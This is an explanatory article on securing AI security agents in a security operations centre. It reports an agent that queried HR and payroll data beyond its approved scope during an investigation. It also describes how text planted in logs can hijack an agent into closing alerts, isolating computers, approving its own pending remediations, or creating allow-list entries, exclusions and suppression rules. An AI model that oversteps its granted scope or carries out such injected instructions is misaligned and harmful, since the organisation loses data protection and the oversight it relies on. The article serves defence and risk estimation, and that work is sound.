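# What a hijacked AI security agent can do with its response permissions, and how to limit the damage

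## How a security agent comes to act for an attacker

A security agent is a language-model system that reads security data and can call tools to investigate or respond. Companies use these agents to sort alerts from their monitoring systems and to work out what happened during an intrusion. Some agents also take countermeasures, such as disabling an account. An agent needs its own credentials for this work, and those credentials may carry response permissions, which are rights to change something during an incident. The agent also reads a lot of text, some of it written by intruders. If that text leads the agent to pursue an intruder's aim, the agent has been hijacked, even though its software and credentials remain intact. The intruder doesn't need a password, because the agent already has the authority to act.

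The general problem is older than language models. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy if someone tricks it into using its own authority for a person who lacks that authority.

### The tools of a SOC, and the path of one alert

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches for intrusions and responds to them. It relies mainly on three systems. The SIEM (security information and event management) system collects the organisation's logs, such as records of sign-ins, network connections and emails, and raises alerts from them. EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software on each computer that reports activity there and carries out response commands, such as isolation, which cuts the computer off from the network except for its link to the EDR service. The identity platform holds accounts, roles and sign-in sessions, and analysts use it to lock out stolen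 accounts.

This example uses an invented company with 5,000 endpoints, meaning computers that run the EDR software. Of these, 200 are servers, including 4 domain controllers, which check passwords for the whole Windows network. The SIEM raises 1,000 alerts a day. The company's security agent closes 900 of them and leaves the other 100 to people.

Suppose the EDR software on a finance laptop reports that a word processor has started a command shell, which word processors rarely do, and the SIEM turns the report into an alert. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes what a commercial agent does next. By default, the agent waits five minutes for late log entries. It makes a first assessment from the alert's details and stops there if the risk looks low. Otherwise, it looks up file hashes, addresses and domains in a threat-intelligence database, searches the logs for related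 network traffic, and rebuilds the chain of programs that led to the suspicious one. It also explains the command lines in plain language. Then it looks for gaps in its findings and plans and runs further searches. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. It ends with a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps.

The invented company's agent can go further and isolate the laptop. The model has no direct connection to the laptop, so it produces a short structured request that names a tool and a target, here "isolate" and the laptop's identifier. Ordinary software around the model sends the request to the EDR service under the agent's credentials. The service checks that those credentials allow the agent to isolate computers, then disconnects the laptop from the network. The result returns to the model as text,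 and the model either requests another tool or finishes by writing its conclusion into the case record, which stores the incident's status, notes, evidence and timeline.

The check in the middle of that loop concerns only whether the agent may isolate computers. Nothing in it concerns why the agent asked.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story about a check of the same kind. The story is set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it would write debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used. They had the compiler record these in a file in SYSX, the directory where the compiler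 itself was stored, so they gave it the right to write to files in that directory.

The same directory held the billing file. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler requested write access to the file, and the operating system granted it because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

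Every component had done what its programmers intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own right over SYSX and the rights of the customer who ran it, but it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy found problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse all files in SYSX, but someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and a programmer would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The system's maintainers added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

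*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. The compiler specified a file and an operation, and the system checked the request against the compiler's standing rights.

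Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. Under this scheme, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, so the request carries its own authority. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing to it. Miller and colleagues caution that removing ambient authority makes it possible to build deputies that nobody can confuse, but does not guarantee it. A program that holds many capabilities and tries each one until a request succeeds is still open to the same abuse.

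### Why the agent is a confused deputy

Security agents share the compiler's weakness. *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes a typical agent as a language model connected to the SIEM, the EDR and the ticketing system, with a set of tools and one or more service accounts (accounts that belong to software) that have real permissions. The agent keeps those permissions whatever it has just read, and outsiders supply some of what it reads. Patel lists log entries, email bodies and ticket notes as places where an attacker can leave instructions. On the finance laptop, the intruder chooses the names of the files he drops and the wording of the commands he runs, and the EDR software copies both into the logs, as it is meant to. A SOC cannot simply withhold such text from the agent, because it is often the evidence the agent has to examine.

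Prompt injection is text planted in data that a model reads, to make the model treat it as an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep instructions separate from data. Older software can often enforce that boundary. For example, a database can accept a customer's name as data that it never executes. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the log entries as one sequence of text, and it tells them apart by learned habit, which works in many cases but not all.

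When it fails on the finance laptop, the intruder's text might lead the agent to judge the alert harmless and close it. The intruder has no SIEM account and could not have closed the alert himself, but the agent can close alerts and does so 900 times a day.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a security agent's model chooses the action as well as the target. This difference affects which defences work. Tymshare's customer chose the file name, but programmers had already fixed what the compiler would do with it, which was to write debugging output to that file. Palo Alto Networks' *Key components and concepts* describes agents that choose the most relevant actions for a request and build them into a plan. Injected text can therefore influence whether such an agent isolates a computer, disables an account, closes an alert or does nothing.

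Capabilities solve only part of this problem. Suppose each alert came with a capability for only the computer it concerned. The agent could then no longer isolate a domain controller while working on a laptop's alert. But an intruder on the laptop wants that laptop's own alert closed. A check on where the target came from would not catch this, because the target properly came from the SIEM and closing alerts is part of the agent's job.

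A security agent can't always use someone else's permissions in place of its own. The attempt on the billing file would have failed if the compiler had opened the debugging file with the customer's permissions, but an agent that starts automatically when an alert appears has no user whose permissions it could use. Some agents do start at an analyst's request and run with that analyst's permissions, which is sensible for other reasons. This does little against injection, because the agent reads the intruder's text while running with the analyst's permissions, and those usually allow what the intruder wants done.

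### Three grades of agent, and what vendors sell

The harm from a hijack depends heavily on what the agent can change. Some agents only advise, others change case data, and others act on computers and accounts. Vendors offered all three kinds in 2026.

An advising agent reads, reasons and reports. A hijacked one can mislead the analyst who relies on it, but a person still has to act on its advice. Google's triage agent, in its basic form, is an advising agent. It is generally available, and Google said in June that it had investigated more than 5 million alerts in total (TechInformed, *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*). The triage agent in CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* range also classifies new detections and recommends next steps. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, announced a Security Analyst Agent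 that runs long investigations across a customer's security data and returns prioritised findings with supporting evidence.

An agent that can change case data can classify or close an alert. This can determine whether a person ever looks at the affected computer, even though the agent does nothing to the computer itself. Microsoft sells an agent of this kind that resolves alerts it judges to be false. Support for phishing alerts is generally available, and support for some cloud and identity alerts is in preview.

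Agents that act on systems hold the response permissions with the most immediate effects. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents* lists an IT agent that contains threats on endpoints and networks and enforces identity changes, and another agent that contains threats and collects forensic data on individual computers. An agent built by a user has at most that user's permissions, so a user who can isolate endpoints can have an agent that does the same. According to the company's *Agentic Assistant security*, agents can use only the actions assigned to them, sensitive actions never run without a user's explicit approval, and an audit dataset records which agent ran each action and for whom. However, the approval rule covers only actions marked "sensitive", and customers can apply that mark themselves. The company's *AI is making adversaries 100x faster* advertises agents that start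 on a person's prompt or an automatic trigger, with customers defining when an agent acts independently.

A product's grade can also change with its configuration. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how to put the triage agent inside a playbook, a prepared sequence of automated response steps. The customer sets which step follows each verdict. A true positive can lead straight to isolating the computer or blocking the user, and a high-confidence false positive can lead to closing the alert. Google's example sends less confident false positives to an analyst. An agent that outputs only a verdict and a confidence level can then isolate computers and close alerts. An attacker who can shift the verdict can trigger the action attached to it, but not one that the customer never connected. In that respect, the arrangement is closer to Hardy's compiler than to an agent that plans freely.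 *Google SecOps Q1 2026 Feature Roundup* (lkirkman, 2026) listed the feature as a public preview in April. Microsoft's products similarly blur the line between giving a verdict and acting on it, since an automated investigation and response feature in its email security product builds on the phishing agent's output.

Someone deciding on permissions should therefore trace where the agent's output ends up, rather than rely on the product's description, and should also check the defaults. In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) introduced vulnerability shielding, a preview feature that is on by default. It protects unpatched systems and applies controls autonomously during an active attack. Microsoft calls it an "AI-based capability", so a language model may or may not choose the controls, but either way a customer who keeps the default has accepted automatic changes to systems.

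### Hijack, honest error and stolen credentials

Agents also do harm with no attacker involved. Patel describes a large financial firm whose agent queried human-resources and payroll data during a phishing investigation to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved that scope, but the agent had a vague prompt and overly broad access. The incident shows how far an over-permissioned agent can reach, but it was an error and is not evidence that anyone has hijacked one. Unlike an agent making a mistake, an attacker can deliberately choose the moment and the alert, and can try again with different wording.

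An attacker who steals the agent's access token can call the EDR service directly from his own machine. This bypasses the model, so its instructions and learned caution offer no protection, and the attacker can use every permission the token carries, including those for which the agent has no tool. In a hijack, by contrast, the attacker doesn't have the token, so he can use only what the agent's tools expose and must get the model to carry out each step.

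Cancelling a stolen token shuts the thief out unless he can steal the next one. Replacing the token after a hijack may not help, because the same agent receives the new one and may read the same text and make the same request again. The SOC has to stop the agent or take away the permission, and then find the text that hijacked it. An isolation command may look identical in the EDR log whether the agent was hijacked or made an honest mistake, with the right account, the usual address and a valid permission. The two cases differ in what the agent had read before it sent the command.

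## Listing what the agent may do and estimating the damage

Before approving an agent's permissions, someone has to list in writing what an intruder could do by hijacking it and estimate the harm that would follow. The estimate is a short calculation, and many of its numbers come from the list.

### The permission inventory

The inventory starts with identities, because an agent often has several. It may have its own service account and also run under the account of whichever analyst starts it. If its verdicts trigger a playbook, the playbook's credentials belong on the list too.

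The next step is to expand each role into the separate actions it allows and list which objects each action reaches, and how many. At the invented company, "all endpoints" becomes "5,000 endpoints, including 4 domain controllers", which is harder to approve without thinking. The last column records whether the SOC could undo the action and, if so, how quickly after noticing it.

It also helps to mark the actions that the agent's tools expose, because a hijack, unlike a stolen token, is limited to those.

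### Microsoft Defender's roles, expanded

Suppose the company uses Microsoft Defender, a family of products that covers endpoints, email and identity. Defender's unified role model lists all their permissions together. In the table below, the permission descriptions follow Microsoft's documentation, and the objects and times are the company's estimates. An "indicator" is an entry that sets how Defender treats a particular file, address or domain, for example by blocking or allowing it.

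| Permission | What it allows | Objects reached | Time to undo, once noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security data basics (read) | View alerts, incidents and devices; search the logs | Records from 5,000 endpoints | Never, if the data has left the company |
| Alerts (manage) | Manage alerts, start automated investigations, run scans, collect forensic data, edit device tags | 1,000 alerts a day; tags on 5,000 endpoints | Seconds to reopen an alert |
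| Response (manage) | Take response actions, approve or dismiss pending remediation, edit the block and allow lists for automation | 5,000 endpoints and the shared lists | About an hour to reconnect isolated computers; seconds to delete a list entry |
| Basic live response (manage) | Open a remote session, download files, perform read-only actions | Files on 5,000 endpoints | Never, if the files have left the company |
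| Advanced live response (manage) | Upload files and run scripts remotely | 5,000 endpoints | Hours or days to rebuild a computer |
| Detection tuning (manage) | Edit custom detections, alert tuning and indicators | Rules covering 5,000 endpoints | Minutes to restore a rule; days to search for what it missed |

The company wants its agent to isolate laptops, so it considers the Response (manage) permission. This permission lets its holder take response actions, including isolation, approve or reject pending remediation, and edit the lists of what Defender's automation blocks and allows. The role model has no setting that grants isolation without the other two powers.

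The bundle matters because these powers cause different kinds of harm. When an agent wrongly isolates a laptop, the laptop's user phones the help desk. No user reports a new allow-list entry, and it stays in effect after the SOC has stopped the agent. An administrator who thinks only about isolation will fail to plan for this less visible harm.

An agent can also use the approval power to bypass a safeguard. Alerts (manage) lets an agent start an automated investigation. If the investigation proposes removing a file and waits for approval, an agent that also holds Response (manage) can approve the removal itself, or dismiss the proposal and leave an intruder's file in place. The company may have intended an analyst to make that decision, but the permissions don't require it.

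The documentation is less clear about whether the agent can edit indicator lists as well as automation lists. Zscaler's *Permission Requirements for Microsoft*, which describes the access one managed security provider (a company that runs detection and response for many customers) asks its customers to grant, shows the same bundle in an older Defender permission, Active remediation actions. There, the lists cover both automation and indicators. Microsoft's conversion table maps that permission to Response (manage) alone, but the unified model puts indicators under Detection tuning. The company should sign in with a test account that has only Response (manage) and check which lists it can edit.

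An agent can avoid the bundle by calling Defender through its programming interface (API), with permissions granted to the application. Zscaler lists separate API permissions for isolating a computer, quarantining a file, updating alerts and managing indicators. An agent with only the isolation permission can't add an indicator, but it can still isolate any of the 5,000 endpoints, because the permission covers every device running Defender's sensor.

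Ready-made roles can be much broader than their names suggest. According to Microsoft's table, the Security operator role in Entra, Microsoft's identity platform, grants the permissions in every row above. These include both levels of live response and all the security settings, including detection tuning. An administrator who chooses this role so that the agent can isolate laptops also lets it run scripts on domain controllers, unless some other setting prevents it. Even the Security reader role includes Response (manage) in Defender for Office 365, the email product.

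Smaller permissions need the same care. Alerts (manage), for example, includes the right to edit device tags. If the company tags its domain controllers and sets a playbook to skip any computer with that tag, an agent with this permission can remove the protection by deleting the tag.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

The inventory describes what the agent could touch before any limits apply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, separates this from the harm that remains afterwards. It defines three measures:

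- The **reachable surface** covers the systems and data open to the agent, what it can do there, and where it can send information.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm still possible after the organisation's security controls have been enforced.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

Suppose the company's agent has one response tool, which isolates endpoints. Software outside the model lets the agent isolate the 4,800 endpoints that aren't servers, but sends every request to isolate one of the 200 servers to an analyst. The reachable surface includes all 5,000 endpoints. The blast radius is mainly the harm from isolating the 4,800, plus whatever the agent could leak or hide with its other tools. The servers add a little to it, because an analyst might approve a bad request.

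If nobody intervened, the most a hijacked agent could do with its response actions is isolate all 4,800 machines. A cap of 40 isolations that only a person can reset would reduce that to 40. A cap of 40 an hour that resets automatically would only slow the agent down, because it could isolate another 40 machines each hour without anyone's approval.

The word "independent" matters in that definition because an approval step doesn't limit the completed effect if the agent can approve its own pending actions. An approval step also covers only the action it applies to. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each message before it goes out. The agent has still read the sensitive records, and it might disclose them by another permitted route.

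Two agents that run the same model and read the same planted text can therefore do very different amounts of damage, depending on their controls. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of an injection that does little in a confined agent with narrow permissions. In an agent with broad file access and stored credentials, the same text could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes.

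### Permissions spread over several agents

An inventory of one agent's permissions can understate what that agent can do if the company has other agents. Suppose a triage agent reads the raw logs and writes notes in the case record, and a response agent, which never sees the logs, reads those notes and isolates computers. An intruder's text in the logs can lead the triage agent to write a false note, and that note can lead the response agent to isolate a computer, even though the triage agent has no response permissions.

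Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege does not catch such combinations. Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, and only while it needs them. Reviewers usually apply it to one identity at a time. Parisel instead draws a graph of the agents, in which an arrow can run from one agent to another if the sender can write to a resource the receiver reads or the two can exchange messages. A message channel counts in both directions because a reply can carry planted text back.

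An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. For the triage agent, that includes isolation.

Approvals need particular attention in such a graph. In Parisel's example, one agent requests a release and writes the evidence for it, while another reads that evidence and controls the decision. The requesting agent can therefore influence the decision on its own request. A SOC would have the same problem if one agent approved isolations based on another agent's notes, because planted text could reach both.

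Parisel keeps an arrow only if the two agents' actions are far enough apart in the organisation. Resources are arranged in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0, divisions at depth 1, and so on. If the smallest unit containing two different resources is at depth D, their distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. If that unit is a division, the distance is 1/8 before the sensitivity factor is applied. In the example, the factor is 1.75, so the distance is about 0.219, which is also the threshold.

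This filter could mislead a SOC whose agents work on closely related systems, where distances are short. Parisel's example includes a real connection with a distance of about 0.014, which the threshold removes from the graph. Setting the threshold to zero keeps every connection, and a SOC with only a handful of agents can review them all by hand. The graph can also overstate the risk, because an arrow doesn't show that the receiving model would act on the planted text, so the method is best used to find combinations worth testing.

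### The damage estimate

The estimate multiplies three chances by the size of the harm:

**expected harm per attempt = chance the agent follows the planted text × chance its permissions allow the action × chance nothing stops the action × size of harm**

The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The harm depends on how many objects the action reaches, how long the SOC takes to notice, and how hard the action is to reverse.

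Suppose the company's agent, with its isolation tool and no cap, follows planted text 2% of the time. Its permissions always allow it to isolate laptops, so the second probability is 1. An automated monitor stops half of the bad requests. The chance of success per attempt is therefore 0.02 × 1 × 0.5, or 1%.

Suppose a successful attempt isolates all 4,800 endpoints and each user loses two hours of work, one before the SOC notices and one while it reconnects the computers. The harm is 9,600 working hours, so the expected harm is 96 hours per attempt. With the cap of 40 isolations, the harm falls to 80 hours and the expected harm to 0.8 hours. To get the same reduction from a better model, the company would need to cut the 2% to about 0.017%.

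How long a change goes unnoticed can matter more than how many objects it affects. An allow-list entry is one object and takes seconds to delete, but an intruder might use it for weeks. The average also hides how large a single loss can be. In the uncapped example the average is 96 hours, but each attempt causes either no damage or 9,600 hours of it. A company that couldn't survive the worst outcome should look at the maximum completed effect, however small the average is.

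Intruders can also try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a company with 1,000 alerts a day, 100 more would increase one day's alerts by 10%, and an intruder could spread them over a month.

### Whether attempts are independent

The 63% estimate assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Tests on older models show how wrong this assumption can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts with a constant 4.7% chance would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with 100.

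VentureBeat reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success in 200 would have been almost certain.

A likely reason is that targets differ. Some combinations of task and planted text nearly always fail, however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed quickly. An average of 2% could mean that every company faces a 2% chance, or that one company in ten faces 20% and the others face zero. In the second case, with half the actions stopped, 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed against the vulnerable company and always fail against the rest, so the overall chance would be about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if every company faced the same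 risk. A company can't tell from the average which group it is in, so it has good reason to test its own agent.

The other half of the calculation, the assumption that the monitor stops half of bad requests, can err in the opposite direction and make the risk look too low. The monitor might catch a random half of bad requests, or it might always catch some kinds of action and never catch others. In the second case, an intruder who learns the pattern will choose an action that gets through. The chance of success per attempt then rises to 2%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts reaches about 87%.

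So the same starting figures can give a chance of success anywhere from about 10% to 87%, and the real chance could fall outside that range. Intruders can improve their text after each failure, which raises the chance. But each failure also leaves text in the logs, and an analyst who spots it can end the attempts early.

### Injection rates published in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests with planted text, which OpenAI calls indirect injection. In OpenAI's internal test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red generated the attacks, and 0.21% of them succeeded against Astra, down from 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

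Gray Swan ran the other test, using 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions. The attacks covered coding, computer use and tool use, and were designed to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time when its safeguards were enabled. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

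Attack success rates vary widely between models from the same company. In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported on another model in the GPT-6 family. That score implies an attack success rate of about 2.9%, roughly 14 times Astra's. A buyer should ask which model a security product runs and whether the vendor can change it without notice.

Anthropic's July results for Claude Opus 5 showed a lower attack success rate on a similar measure. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers in Gray Swan's general test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A browser agent running Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 scenarios. The OpenAI and Anthropic tests may have used different attacks and safeguards, so we can't tell which model is safer by comparing 2.0% with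 8.5%. Anthropic has since released newer models, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in resistance to indirect injection.

A model that resists every attack in one setting can still fail in another. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in the constrained coding environment that VentureBeat described, but when it used a graphical interface, attackers eventually got through 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, tests longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says had not been breached in any other known benchmark.

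None of these published rates comes from a security agent reading alerts, a job that routinely involves text written by intruders. They also measure success in test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's figures are not the probability of a breach in real use. In the damage estimate, the published rates can at most suggest a value for the chance that the agent follows planted text.

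At Astra's rate of 0.21%, each attempt to hijack the company's agent would have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding with the monitor in place, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 10%. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.9%, the chance over 100 attempts would be about 76%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, but the company has no measured rate for its own agent and can't control how many times an intruder tries. It can be much surer of how many computers the agent can isolate, because software outside the model enforces that limit.

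## Allowlists, exclusions and suppression rules that favour the attacker

A hijacked agent can do serious harm without disrupting anyone's work. If it can change detection settings, an intruder may want it to create an exception, a standing instruction to let something pass. Exceptions include exclusions, which make a security product ignore a particular file, path, address or account, and suppression rules, which hide or automatically resolve alerts that match a pattern. SOCs routinely create both for good reasons.

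### Four kinds of exception

An exception can switch off blocking, alerting or recording, but few switch off all three. The table covers Microsoft's products, including Sentinel, its SIEM. It lists Linux global exclusions separately because they switch off more than other path exclusions do.

| Exception | Where it takes effect | Blocking | Alerts | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed file hash | Antivirus and automated investigation | Mostly stops | Stop | Should continue |
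| Antivirus path exclusion | Antivirus | Antivirus blocking stops | EDR alerts can continue | Continues |
| Global exclusion (Linux) | EDR sensor | Real-time blocking stops | Stop, except from network protection | Stops |
| Suppression rule | EDR alert queue or SIEM | Continues | Closed, hidden or never created | Continues |
| Trusted location or account | Identity platform | Extra sign-in checks stop | May decrease | Continues |

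A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so allowing one hash allows only exact copies of one file. According to Microsoft's *Indicator of compromise (IoC) overview*, Defender's antivirus then doesn't detect or block the file, no alert appears, and automated investigation ignores a "bad" verdict on it. According to Microsoft's *Create indicators for files*, Defender applies application control and SmartScreen, a reputation filter, before the allow entry, so either can still block the file. A block entry for the same hash also overrides the allow entry, but Microsoft gives an entry for a specific group of devices precedence over one for all devices. An allow entry for one group could therefore let a ransomware file run on that group's devices even if the SOC has blocked it everywhere. Allow entries for addresses and domains similarly open sites that Defender would otherwise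 block.

A path exclusion applies to a location, so it also covers any file an intruder puts there later. On Windows, the antivirus skips the excluded folder, but Microsoft's *Configure and validate exclusions based on file extension and folder location* warns that files in it can still trigger EDR alerts. Linux has an antivirus exclusion with much the same effect, and also a global exclusion, which Microsoft says discards matching events at the sensor, before any processing. An investigator who later searches the EDR data won't find those events.

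Suppression rules leave blocking in place and change what people see. In Defender, an automatically resolved alert stays on the list of resolved alerts, while a hidden one disappears "from the entire system". According to Microsoft, a Sentinel automation rule closes matching incidents as they appear and records why, whereas an edit to the detection query can prevent the alert from being created. In Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives*, "snoozing" a rule pauses only the notifications, and the alerts still accumulate. Anyone told that the agent has "muted" a rule should ask which of these it did.

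The identity platform has exceptions too. A company might require a second sign-in factor only when people connect from outside its network. Microsoft's *Conditional Access* explains how administrators can mark address ranges as trusted and exempt them from such a policy. If a hijacked agent added the intruder's address, a stolen password might be enough to sign in. If it exempted the account instead, the password might be enough from any address. Microsoft also uses trusted locations to calculate risk, so a false entry could make the sign-in look safer than it is. MITRE's *Modify Authentication Process* (2024) records that Scattered Spider, a criminal group, has added trusted locations to victims' policies.

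Defender's Detection tuning (manage) permission covers indicators and alert tuning, but creating trusted locations requires at least the Conditional Access Administrator role.

### Why the harm outlasts the hijack

A hijack may end within minutes, when the agent finishes the alert that contained the planted text, but any exception the agent created stays in force and changes every later decision that depends on it. The antivirus lets the attacker's file run, automated investigation ignores its own verdict, and analysts don't open a case because they see no alert. Even if the agent is working normally again by then, it can't investigate an alert it never receives.

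Switching the agent off doesn't undo the changes it made. Microsoft sells an agent that recommends changes to sign-in policies, and when a customer removes it, any policies created or updated from its suggestions stay in place. This makes sense for good policies, but a bad policy would also remain in force.

An exception also reduces the number of times an intruder has to succeed. Suppose an intrusion at the invented company will raise five alerts, and the agent follows planted text 2% of the time. To get the agent to close all five separately, the intruder has to succeed five times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of that would be 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. Getting the agent to create a suppression rule beforehand that matches all five takes one success, a 2% chance. One success is still easier than five in practice, but the real gap is probably much smaller, because text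 that works on one alert is likely to work on the next.

### Why a bad exception looks ordinary

The SOC was already adding exclusions to the list, and the visible effect of another one is fewer alerts, which the SOC wanted.

*Managing Exclusions for Microsoft Security Solutions*, a Practical 365 article by SOC team lead Thijs Lecomte, describes a customer whose ServiceNow system triggered an incident during its scheduled nightly backup. Without an exception, someone would have had to close that incident every day. Vendors also tune out alerts. In February 2026, Microsoft enabled a set of built-in tuning rules by default. These rules remove some low-severity alerts from the open queue but leave them available for investigation.

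Some companies already let agents write suppression rules. Ballmer (2026), in *Agentic AI Security*, demonstrates a product from the security company LimaCharlie. A user asks the agent to examine the three noisiest detection rules and suppress their alerts if it is highly confident that the activity is harmless. The agent writes three suppression rules, applies them and tests them without waiting for approval. Ballmer reports no hijack. However, the main safeguard in the demonstration is the agent's confidence, which an attacker would try to change by planting text. The agent can confirm by testing that each rule suppresses the alerts it should match, but not that those alerts were harmless. Alert frequency is also a poor guide to whether activity is harmless, because an intruder's activity can add to it.

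Red Canary, another security company, gives people more control. In *The key of AI*, Straka describes how customers write plain-language instructions about what is normal in their environment. Once these are reviewed, an agent applies them to each suspected threat, and customers can audit whatever it suppresses. Early users saw up to 80% fewer false positives in identity-related detections. A company that refuses all help with tuning would give up reductions like this.

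### The Octo Tempest intrusion

Intruders were creating exceptions long before AI security agents existed. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists malware that adds them on the computers it infects. QakBot can add its own files to Defender's exclusion list, and Raspberry Robin can exclude the entire main drive. An exception made in a central console can apply to every computer the console manages.

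Microsoft's *Octo Tempest Ransomware & Extortion* (Cyberattack Report No. 4) describes an intrusion in which attackers used such a console. Octo Tempest is Microsoft's name for Scattered Spider, as the US government advisory *Scattered Spider* (IC3, 2023) confirms. The attackers were people, and the report mentions no AI agent.

The attackers had been targeting the company with phishing emails and text messages. They persuaded its help desk to remove a highly privileged user's second sign-in factor. They were convincing because they already had personal information about the user, probably from an earlier intrusion. They also reset the user's password through the self-service system. After signing in, they registered their own second factor, then altered the company's sign-in system so that they could sign in as any user without that user's password.

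Next, they searched the company's documents and email for information about its IT processes and its VPN, which connects remote staff to the internal network, and used what they found to connect. There they found credentials for the company's EDR service, signed in to its portal and changed the settings to allow a known ransomware hash. The EDR platform raised alerts, but the company wasn't monitoring it closely enough and didn't deal with them. Finally, the attackers used the company's device-management system to send the ransomware, BlackCat, to all its systems.

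According to the report's timeline, the ransomware encrypted computers without sufficient protection, but Defender's antivirus or EDR blocked it on the computers running them. Microsoft doesn't name the EDR product in which the attackers had allowed the hash. If it was another vendor's product, that would explain why Defender still blocked the file, since an exception normally applies only in the product that stores it.

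A hijacked agent with the same permission could make the same change in the EDR portal. The portal accepted the attackers' change because the credentials they used were valid. They first had to deceive the help desk, get onto the VPN and find EDR credentials, which an intruder who hijacks an agent can skip.

The intruder would still need a way to run the ransomware. Octo Tempest had the device-management system for that, but an agent that can only edit allow entries wouldn't give an intruder any way to do it. The case also doesn't show how easily planted text could get a model to allow a hash that threat databases list as ransomware. In July 2025, Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025) still listed EDR and device-management tools among those the group exploits.

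### A narrow exception and a broad one

Suppose the invented company's antivirus keeps flagging an in-house tool on one developer's laptop. The agent could stop the false alarm by allowing the tool's hash on that laptop for 24 hours, or by excluding the tool's folder on all 5,000 endpoints with no end date.

The narrow exception covers one endpoint for 24 hours, or 24 endpoint-hours. If the broad exception stays in place until a review finds it 90 days later, it will have covered 5,000 endpoints for 90 days, or 10.8 million endpoint-hours, which is 450,000 times as much. It also applies to any program an intruder copies into the folder, including on the four domain controllers. Endpoint-hours measure opportunity rather than damage, but an intruder who finds the broad exception months later can still use it.

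Narrow exceptions take more work to maintain. If an exception matches a tool's hash, the false alarm returns with each new version because the hash changes. For the ServiceNow backup, Lecomte and his customer considered matching the command line, the server, and the software's name and version. Lecomte advised leaving out the version so that an update wouldn't break the exception, and relying on periodic reviews to catch changes in how the backup worked.

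Each limit protects against something different. Restricting an exception to one hash would not have stopped Octo Tempest, which sent the same file everywhere and so needed only one hash. Restricting it to one computer would have kept the rest of the company protected. A 24-hour limit does little against an intruder whose ransomware is ready to run, but it stops that intruder, or a later one, from using the exception weeks afterwards.

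### Choices for the permission owner

The safest arrangement that still uses the agent's analysis is to let it propose exceptions and have people create them. Waiting for a person does less harm here than with other response actions, because exceptions are rarely urgent. If an analyst takes a day to approve one, the SOC has another day of false alarms, whereas a day's delay in isolating an infected laptop could let an intruder spread.

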